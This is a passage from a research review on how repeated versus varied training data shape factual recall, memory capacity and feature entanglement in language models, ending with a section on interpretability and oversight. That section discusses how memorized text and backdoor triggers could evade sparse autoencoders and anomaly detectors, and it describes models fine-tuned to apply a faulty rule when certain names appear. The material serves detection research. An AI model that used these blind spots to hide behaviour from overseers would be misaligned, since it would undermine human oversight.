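Every model trained for the same number of updates. With one biography per person, that meant about 540 passes over the data. With five, a model trained on each biography only about 108 times, but it still trained on each person's facts about 540 times.

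| Texts per person | Wording | Sentence order | Questions answered | Employer predicted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% | About 2% |
| 1 | One version | Random | 4.4% | 21% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | 41% | 6% |
| 5 | One version | Random | 70% | 97% |
| 5 | Five versions | Random | 96.6% | Almost 100% |

The fourth column is an average over all six attributes. Even the models that did badly had memorized the biographies, since they predicted more than 99% of the attribute tokens correctly when given the preceding text. More repetition did not solve the problem, as a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the fixed biographies. Forgetting during fine-tuning was not the main cause, because a much lighter form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged improved accuracy only slightly.

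### Why a model can recite a fact but not answer a question

The last column of the table shows where in the text the employer could be decoded from the model's activations. Allen-Zhu and Li froze each trained model, ran it on biographies, and trained a linear classifier to predict the first token of the employer's name from the final-layer activations at positions just before each attribute.

With one fixed text per person, in which the employer was the fifth attribute, the classifier did no better than chance until the token immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five wordings in random order, it could identify the employer from little more than the person's name, before the biography had given any attribute.

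Next-token prediction explains the difference. In the fixed text, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study, so the model can use all of them to predict it. The birth date and city alone almost always identify the person, because 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities make 13.4 million combinations for only 100,000 people. The model can therefore learn that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton who studied at MIT works for Meta, without ever linking the employer to the name. It would then lack the details it needs to answer a question that gives only the name.

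Random order removes this shortcut because the employer sometimes comes first, and the model must then predict it from the name alone. One random order per person is not enough, since the employer comes first for only about one person in six. In the fixed text, the birth date always came right after the name, which is why models trained on that text answered 33% of questions about birth dates but did poorly on everything else.

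Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation on biographies that always gave the birth date before the birth city but varied other parts of the order. The classifier predicted the city much more accurately once the date had appeared.

Varied text about some people can help a model answer questions about people who have only one text. Adding five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people raised accuracy on people with a single randomly ordered biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead did not have this effect, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the text that lacks variety. Including questions about half the people from the start of training also helped. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with one fixed text per person, but questions made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

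### How the number of exposures affects storage

Perhaps the models trained on fixed text simply stored less. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models store about such people:

bits per parameter = N × [log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's losses, in nats, are p₁ on a whole name and p₂ on all of a person's attributes. A model that has learned everything has p₁ = ln N and p₂ = 0. For 100,000 people, it stores 10.6 bits per name and 47.6 bits per set of attributes, or 5.8 million bits in total.

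These measurements gave the earlier figures of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters could hold 21 times the information in the 100,000 biographies. A lack of capacity therefore did not cause the failure to answer questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared 1,000 passes over one fixed biography per person with 1,000 exposures whose wording and order kept changing. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases, but slightly less with the fixed text because they also used capacity to memorize sentence structure. However, models trained on the fixed text could use almost none of the facts to answer questions. In these experiments, the number of exposures mainly determined how much a model stored, but the model needed varied text to retrieve a fact from a person's name. Rephrasing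 a scarce corpus could therefore make its facts more usable even if it adds no information.

Uninformative text in the corpus can also reduce how much models store. With seven tokens of it for every useful one, models stored about a twentieth as much about facts shown 100 times. Placing a special token at the start of every useful document reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The effect of uninformative text makes it harder to infer a model's size from what it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for such estimates, but a model could store far less than that about facts it has rarely seen.

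### Frequency and linear relations in larger models

Real corpora don't let researchers control the number of exposures, but they can count them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when a model represents a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, in a simple linear form:

o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and o is the final representation, from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". W and b must be the same for every musician. To test whether the model's answers depend on this relation, the researchers used it to edit the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that produce the intended change.

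For 24 factual relations, they compared this score with how often the subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence, averaged over the pairs in each relation. The correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed a threshold:

| Model | Parameters | Approximate co-occurrences needed |
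|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The timing of these co-occurrences did not seem to matter in the OLMo models. Relations between very common pairs already had a linear form after 41 billion training tokens, early in a run of about 2 trillion. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

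A model can also recall facts without representing them this way. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, although the causality score was only 44%.

These counts do not distinguish 1,000 copies of one page from 1,000 separately written mentions. Merullo and colleagues did not study whether the presentation of facts affects the result, but they speculate that it has little effect. The biography experiments give a reason to doubt this. Varying the texts did not change how often each person's name and employer appeared together, but a linear classifier could find the employer from the start only when the order varied. That comparison used much smaller models and tested individual attributes rather than one linear map for a whole relation, so it does not show that the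 thresholds are wrong. Merullo and colleagues also note that their results are correlations, because testing causation would require training new models with different counts.

### Mathematical tasks that benefit from exact repeats

Exact repetition can also help a model learn. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with 35 million parameters on two arithmetic tasks. One was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, scored by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model could recognize. The other was to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. They fixed the total number of training examples, at about a billion for the first task and 600 million for the second, and varied how many were distinct.

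| Distinct examples | Divisors recognized, out of 100 | Multiplication accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | About 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| Practically all new | 27 | 3.0% |

Models trained about 42 times on each of 25 million divisor problems did more than twice as well as models trained only on new problems. Models trained on far fewer distinct problems overfitted. Multiplication results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With 50 million examples, seven of 25 models learned the task almost perfectly, while others learned only part of it.

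Repeating a small random subset also worked. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a pool of 50,000 divisor problems, each shown about 3,000 times, and generated new problems for the rest. The average score rose from 25 to 67. Choosing the repeated problems more carefully brought little or no improvement, and replacing them after 10 to 100 repeats made no difference. But the models failed to learn when repeated and new problems were in separate batches.

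This seems to contradict Hernandez and colleagues, whose language models got worse when a tenth of the training tokens came from a heavily repeated pool. But memorizing ordinary text can keep lowering training loss, whereas memorizing arithmetic answers doesn't help once a model has learned to solve every problem, as in grokking.

### Frequent people and varied texts

Experiments on learning facts suggest how repetition and variety can both be useful. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also trained small models on invented biographies, but generated a new text each time a person appeared, so a model might see the same person many times without seeing the same biography text twice. To check that the model had learned more than particular sentences, they tested each person's facts in templates it had never seen used for that person.

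The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute was overall, such as which cities appeared most often. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time before they learned facts about individuals. The length of this flat phase was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the flat phase, the models developed attention patterns for looking up facts by name. Until these patterns exist, when a model predicts the wrong employer, the training signal spreads over many irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. The researchers tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the flat phase, and the new model skipped that phase.

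Showing some people more often shortened the flat phase, because the model could develop the lookup circuit on them and then use it for everyone else. The researchers showed the person ranked i in proportion to

1/i^α

When α is 0, everyone appears equally often. At 0.7, the top-ranked person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the flat phase most. Once the circuit exists, the imbalance becomes a disadvantage because the model is slow to learn about people who rarely appear. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally gave better final results than any fixed distribution the researchers tried.

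Zucchet and colleagues' theory of sparse attention describes a similar process. If one input appears often, the model quickly learns to use it. This increases the model's attention to the position where relevant inputs appear, which helps it learn from less common ones.

The same process might explain Charton and Kempe's results. Their models also went through long flat phases, and repetition could have helped them form a useful circuit sooner. But Charton and Kempe did not examine their models' circuits, so this explanation is untested. If the explanation is right, repetition helps a model develop a general method, while varied text helps it connect each fact to the name it will need later. Zucchet and colleagues also found that random sentence order was crucial in their biographies, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results.

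### Teaching facts to a pretrained model

A large pretrained model already has circuits for recalling facts, so it might need less variety to learn a new fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either as one statement repeated in two formats or through 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

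Models trained on repeated statements could often state the fact but not use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently help the model use the fact. Training on varied questions that only asked the model to recall or paraphrase the fact reduced the gap to 5.4 points, so the model did not need worked examples of how to apply the fact.

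Variety also affected how well the 4-billion-parameter model remembered earlier facts. After learning 20 facts one after another, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if the researchers had taught every fact by repetition, and 46% if they had used varied examples. To find out why, they chose the training method for one fact separately from the method for the ten that followed. Only the later training clearly affected accuracy on the original fact. Whichever way the model had learned that fact, accuracy was 8–9% when the researchers taught the later facts by repetition and 44–48% when they used varied examples.

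In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier, but still gave a sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. The median case kept 69% of the original increase in log-probability. As with the fixed biographies, the model still held information about the text but could not use it to answer questions.

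## Are data-limited models more entangled than compute-optimal ones?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing the features of language models that differ only in how much their training data is repeated. Related experiments suggest that a feature overlaps less with others when it makes up a larger share of the training data, even if that larger share comes only from repeating the same examples. But repeating a whole corpus leaves every feature's share unchanged, so we can't infer from those results whether a data-limited model is more entangled than a compute-optimal one.

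### Measuring overlap

A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, write it as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Entanglement matters to anyone who edits activations. If the directions for "toxic" and "informal" have a cosine of 0.6, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.6 units along the second.

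When N features share fewer dimensions, M, the Welch bound says that

largest entanglement ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

For 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or 0.43. No arrangement of 12 features gets that low because, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* points out, directions can meet the bound only if there are at most M(M + 1)/2 of them, which is ten in four dimensions. The lowest possible value for 12 is 0.50. One way to reach it is to use every direction in which two of the four coordinates have equal size and the other two are zero, since any two are 60 or 90 degrees apart.

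The bound applies to the most entangled feature, and others can be much less entangled. If one of the 12 features has a dimension to itself, its entanglement is 0, but the other 11 must share the remaining three dimensions, and their bound rises to 0.52. A fair comparison between models therefore has to cover many features.

In a large model, the bound depends almost entirely on width. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.015 for 100,000 features and barely higher for a million, because it approaches 1/√M, where M is the width. Halving the width raises the bound by about 40%, so comparing entanglement requires models of the same width.

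High entanglement can be harmless. The five features in the toy pentagon each have an entanglement of 0.81 because features two places apart point in nearly opposite directions. This interference is negative, so the network's ReLU removes most of it. Li, Chen and colleagues still count negative overlap because a feature and its opposite, such as "polite" and "rude", lie on the same line.

Overlap between features can also carry information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that features may overlap because their meanings are related, in which case forcing them apart could distort them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words found in internet texts. They argue that viewing overlap as interference is incomplete when features are correlated, and describe an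 arrangement that produces clusters of related words. So a data-limited model could have low entanglement because it never learned that two things are related.

### More copies of the same sequences

Li, Chen and colleagues studied the effect of frequency in a very small transformer with four layers and a four-dimensional representation. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which steps through the same four tokens in its own order. Each chain therefore yields only four distinct sequences, presumably one for each starting token, and the researchers counted each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They then made one chain rarer than the others to varying degrees and trained ten networks on each mixture.

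The rare chain's features were the most entangled when the chain contributed little data. As the chain contributed more, their entanglement fell sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8. That average is far above the 0.50 that 12 features could reach, so these networks did not pack their features efficiently.

In this experiment, "more data" means more copies of the same four sequences, so frequency lowered entanglement without added variety. The toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* drew new samples at every training step, and its more frequent features also tended to have stronger representations that overlapped less. Frequency seems to reduce entanglement whether or not examples repeat, which fits the link between frequency and linear relations in larger models.

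If a developer repeats a small collection of text many times during training, the features in that collection become more frequent relative to everything else. They should become easier to separate, perhaps at the expense of other features, much as repeated examples displaced general features in Jermyn's toy networks. If the developer repeats the whole corpus equally, relative frequencies stay the same, so the Markov-chain result gives no reason to expect a change in how easily features separate.

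Scarcity could still increase entanglement by reducing variety. Suppose every legal document in a small corpus is also formal. The model then gains little from representing "legal" and "formal" separately, and repeating those documents won't add a counterexample. A larger corpus might contain informal discussions of law that force the model to separate the two. The Markov-chain experiment can't test this, because none of its datasets contained more than 12 distinct sequences.

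### Toxic text and steering

Li, Chen and colleagues next trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, which is filtered to remove toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

To measure how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was larger among the best heads, and more heads reached high accuracy in the model trained with 4chan text.

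The researchers interpret this as lower entanglement, but probe accuracy doesn't measure how much directions overlap. A direction can separate toxic from harmless text very well and still lie close to the direction for profanity or politics. The added posts also made toxic text both more frequent and more varied, so this experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and variety as the toy experiment did.

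Steering comes closer to testing for overlap, because it reveals side effects. Li, Chen and colleagues moved the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at one of three strengths, while the model generated text. They scored the toxicity of that text from 0 to 100 and measured the model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
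|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model was with strong steering, and its loss rose by 0.03 nats, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. But when both models were steered at the same medium or strong setting, its loss rose about twice as much as the C4 model's. The same setting may not change both models equally, so comparing them at the same loss or the same toxicity is fairer.

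The table covers prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. On a second set, Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage was much smaller. The 4chan model under medium steering scored 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model under strong steering scored 13.3 with a loss of 2.88.

Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose with more, although the models kept getting better at recognizing toxic statements. If frequency steadily reduced entanglement and entanglement determined how well steering works, steering should have kept improving too, so something else must also matter. Adding 4chan text also helped other methods. After preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, toxicity was 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text.

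These experiments are reasonable evidence that a model needs enough examples of a property before people can control that property well. They are weaker evidence about repetition, since none of the OLMo runs varied how often a document appeared.

### Measures of a whole model

Researchers can also measure a model's geometry without listing its features. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a matrix really uses:

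effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ × ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

The singular values σₖ describe how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions, and pₖ is each direction's share of the total. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

Effective rank does not measure entanglement. Four perpendicular features of equal strength and the 12 features spaced 60 or 90 degrees apart both have an effective rank of 4, but entanglement is 0 for the first set and 0.50 for the second.

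Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* that training settings also strongly affect effective rank. They studied 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, and measured effective rank in the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into a score for each token. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, with many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum.

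Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised effective rank without reliably improving performance. Models trained on more tokens also had a higher effective rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates constant by enlarging the batches, so the extra text may not be the cause. They advise comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings. A data-limited model often needs stronger weight decay than one trained on fresh text, and that alone could change its effective rank.

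The stage of training matters too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated effective rank from the models' final-layer activations on 15,000 texts. They followed open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through pretraining and found the same sequence in each family:

1. Effective rank collapses while the learning rate is warming up.
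2. It then expands two- to threefold. Near the end of this phase, the models' predictions agree most closely with counts of short word sequences in the training corpus.
3. The representation contracts again along its less important directions. Most of the improvement on factual questions comes in this phase.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe the agreement in the second phase as memorization, but counts of short sequences also help to predict new text, so it is not memorization in the sense used here. Two models can still have different effective ranks because one is further through the phases, so researchers should compare whole training runs and not only the final checkpoints.

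Local intrinsic dimension describes the space around individual points. A crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional box, but an ant on it can move in only two dimensions. *Less is More* (2025) estimates this number for token representations from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its two nearest neighbors. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, then

probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = x^(−d)

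For points on a line, half the time the second-nearest neighbor is more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one in 1,000 cases. The researchers fit the dimension, d, within small neighborhoods and average the results.

They tested the measure on grokking, using addition modulo 197. In networks that learned to solve new problems, the dimension of the training data rose at first, then dropped as test accuracy began to climb. Networks trained on only 10% or 15% of the equations did not generalize within the 60,000 updates shown, and the dimension rose and stayed high. The calculation used only training data, so a developer could watch for the drop without a test set.

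Overfitting produced the opposite change. As a model learned to recognize emotions in dialogue, its average dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first epoch, then climbed to about 8 as loss on held-out examples rose. In another task, tracking what a user wants during a conversation, held-out loss began to rise early while accuracy kept improving. The dimension kept falling until accuracy leveled off, so in that task it tracked accuracy more closely than held-out loss did.

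These results, like the ICR measurements of image generators, suggest that a model fitting too few examples spreads its representations over more local dimensions. But these results come from small arithmetic networks and fine-tuned models, not from pretraining on repeated text. The measured dimensions also depend on a model's architecture, so only changes from a common starting point are informative.

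### How reproducible are the features?

To compare features that nobody has listed in advance, researchers would probably train a sparse autoencoder on each model. The difficulty is that two autoencoders can disagree about the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if it passed two tests:

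- The encoder weights, which detect a feature, and the decoder weights, which write it back, both led to the same match.
- Both sets of weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Autoencoders with 32,000 entries, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder that uses a ReLU. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

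Any comparison between language models has to allow for differences between autoencoders trained on the same model. Suppose two autoencoders trained on one model share 42% of their entries, and two trained on different models share 38%. The evidence that the models differ is the gap of four percentage points, and even that may be chance. The 62% of entries that the second pair doesn't share is not a measure of how many features differ between the models.

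Comparing groups of features may be more reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That rate is much higher than in Llama 3 8B, but the model was different and the dictionary was smaller. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

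Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. The features were not random noise, so a study of repeated data should compare the regions that groups of features cover as well as individual directions.

Unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to particular strings of characters. A direction for one memorized page would probably also be rare and tied to exact wording. If so, autoencoders may be least reliable for the features that matter most here.

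The amount of data used to train the autoencoder can also confound the comparison. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although even the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations fairly well. A researcher who trained one autoencoder on a data-limited model's small corpus and another on a compute-optimal model's large one could mistake this effect for a difference between the models. Training both autoencoders on the same amount of the same text would avoid this problem.

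### The nearest existing comparison

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to the needed experiment in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, but they varied the source of the text, not how often it repeated. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B each on text it had generated, had the new model generate more, and continued for five generations. A control model received fresh human-written text in each generation, with the same number of tokens and updates.

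An autoencoder trained on the original model fit later generations progressively worse, especially in Gemma's later layers. After further training on each new model, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as in the control. In Pythia, however, probes that used only the few most relevant dictionary entries still did worse than in the control, while probes that used every entry did about as well. Information that had been in one entry was apparently now spread over several.

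Good reconstruction doesn't rule out entanglement. On a map, a point one kilometer east of the origin has the coordinates (1, 0). If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the point stays where it is, but both coordinates are now about 0.71 in size, so describing it takes two nonzero numbers instead of one.

Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition. By the fifth generation, the Pythia model trained on its own text also had a prediction loss 0.75 nats higher than its control on human-written text, so the spread of information over more entries might be typical of any worse model. Model-written text probably has less variety than human text, as repeated text does, but it also contains the model's errors. These results are therefore weak evidence about repetition.

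### A direct test

A direct test could start from Chudnovsky and colleagues' run, which trained a 344-million-parameter model on 6.9 billion fresh tokens. Researchers would train the same model on smaller random samples of that corpus for more passes.

| Unique tokens | Passes | Unique tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1 | 20 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 | 5 |
| 430 million | 16 | 1.3 |
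| 108 million | 64 | 0.3 |

Every run uses the same model and processes the same number of tokens, so compute is equal. Keeping width and depth fixed matters because the Welch bound depends on width and because models of different shapes may learn different features. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that under the usual account of superposition, a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one with the same loss have different features.

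A second set of runs would repeat only part of the data, using Chudnovsky and colleagues' mixture of fresh and repeated tokens, with repeat counts above and below the most damaging one. Comparing the two sets would help separate the effect of frequency from that of variety.

Researchers would need to compare models trained on repeated and fresh data at equal held-out loss as well as equal compute, because the repeated-data models will usually have a higher loss at equal compute. They could match the loss by training fresh-data models of the same shape on fewer tokens, letting each run finish its learning-rate schedule. Those models would be trained on less text in total, so this comparison is also flawed. A difference in entanglement that appeared in both comparisons would be much more convincing than one that appeared in only one.

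Weight decay should be the same across the main runs. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, weak weight decay led networks to represent nearly every feature with some overlap, while strong weight decay led them to drop the rarer ones. So a strongly regularized model might look less entangled only because it represents fewer features. Another set of runs should tune weight decay separately for each amount of data, as a developer would.

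Every condition needs several models with different random seeds and, for the smaller datasets, different samples of documents. With five models per condition, a difference in average entanglement would have to be about 1.5 times the typical variation between seeds to be distinguishable from chance. Each model would also need several autoencoders, all with the same dictionary size and training text.

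The main measurement should work without autoencoders. Researchers could choose a few hundred properties in advance, such as language, topic, tense and toxicity, and label a set of new texts for each. They would then fit a direction for every property in every model and calculate how entangled it is with the others. The texts should include unusual combinations, such as informal writing about law, so that related properties can be separated. Steering along the same directions would show whether overlap matters in practice, provided the researchers compare side effects when the intended behavior has changed by the same amount.

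Repeating the whole corpus doesn't change the relative frequencies of properties, so if entanglement rose with the number of passes, the likely reason would be lack of variety. Frequency would be the better explanation if entanglement changed only when part of the corpus was repeated, falling for properties common in the repeated documents and rising for others.

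## What does this mean for interpretability and oversight?

Experiments with small models clearly show that repeated data can raise a model's test scores without improving its abilities. Repeated data may also leave stored text inside a model where current tools are unlikely to find it, though this is mostly an inference from how sparse autoencoders work. Developers train models on documents about how the models should behave, and repeating a few of these documents could teach a model their wording without changing its behavior.

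### Rare features and dictionary size

A datapoint feature activates only on its training example or something very similar. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a sample of activations, so it is unlikely to learn an entry for a feature that is rarely active in that sample.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets its own entry. They trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entries. If an autoencoder had n live entries, meaning entries active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, a concept that came up once in every n tokens had about an even chance of having its own.

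| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Live entries | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 in 3 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million |

The model could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. A missing entry therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge.

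Suppose a training run of 100 billion tokens includes the same 100-token page 100 times. The page appears once per billion tokens, so by this rule a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including it. If the page's direction were active at all 100 tokens, it would be active on one token in 10 million, which is near the limit of the largest dictionary. In either case, the autoencoder's training data has to include the page. If researchers train it on deduplicated text, the page may never appear, and then no dictionary would be large enough. They might also dismiss an entry that did represent the page, because a sample of 10 million tokens has only about a 1% chance of including the page.

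*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder for bird photographs that had no dedicated entry for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs showed. In the same paper, scores for how well entries matched concepts rose with dictionary size even in untrained autoencoders, so some apparent matches in a large dictionary are due to chance.

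A better remedy is to train the autoencoder on more relevant text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with 9,200 tokens of physics writing, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection, and trained an existing autoencoder further on them. Its entries covered more of the rare physics terms than those of an autoencoder trained further on general web text. They also tried a loss that gives more weight to inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly:

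tilted loss = (1/t) × ln[(1/N) × Σ e^(t × Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the loss on input i, N is the number of inputs, and t sets how strongly the worst cases count. If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the last input contributes 5% of the ordinary total. With t = 2, it contributes 97% of the sum inside the logarithm. With this loss, the entries covered more rare concepts but were less precise.

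The retrieval method requires researchers to know what they are looking for. This matters less for repeated documents, because a developer can search the corpus for text that appears many times and train an autoencoder on it. But the autoencoder can overfit too. When Muhamed and colleagues made several passes over their small starting set, the autoencoder got worse at reconstructing activations on physics text in a different format.

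### Noise in the connections between features

To reconstruct a circuit, researchers need the connections between features as well as the features themselves. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows how superposition adds false connections, called interference weights. In the toy network that rebuilds its input, the connection between two features is the dot product of their arrows. If five arrows of length 1 form a pentagon, each feature has a connection of 1 to itself and 0.31 to each neighbor, even if the two features are unrelated.

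Researchers trained two networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so the researchers could not remove the interference by ignoring small weights.

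A more principled test is to remove one connection at a time and measure how much the loss rises. But with 10 million features, there are 100 trillion possible connections to test. Olah and colleagues therefore considered signs of a real connection that take less computation to measure, such as how often the connection has an effect.

These tests could easily discard the connections of a datapoint feature. Suppose one connection lowers the loss by 5 nats on a single token of a memorized page, and that token comes up once per billion tokens. Removing the connection would raise the average loss by five billionths of a nat. That increase would look like noise, even though the model could not recite the page without the connection.

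Researchers can avoid much of the problem by tracing how a model handles a single input, as attribution graphs do. Olah's team developed these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. The method could explain how a model recites a page that researchers already suspect it has memorized, but it wouldn't find memorized pages they don't suspect. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They also think interference weights may matter little for alignment, though they aren't fully convinced.

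### Flagging answers that come from stored examples

When the toy-model paper appeared, one of its researchers suggested in an online discussion that datapoint features could help with anomaly detection, which means recognizing when a model gives an answer for an unusual reason. Jermyn's networks with repeated examples contained both general features and hard-coded special cases. If overseers could tell when a special case was active, they could flag the response even if it looked normal. The same approach might reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

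Superposition can make a stored example hard to tell apart from a combination of general features. Suppose a model represents one repeated example and four general features as arrows of length 1 pointing from the center of a pentagon to its corners. If the two features next to the example are both active at a strength of about 1.6, their arrows add up to the example's arrow, so the activations are the same as when the example itself is active. One researcher concluded that detecting anomalies is probably not much easier than understanding the whole model. Another participant replied that a detector only has to flag that something atypical has happened, not identify which direction caused it.

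In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection more generally. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They built detectors from the models' activity on easy Alice prompts, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob prompts among harder questions with new names.

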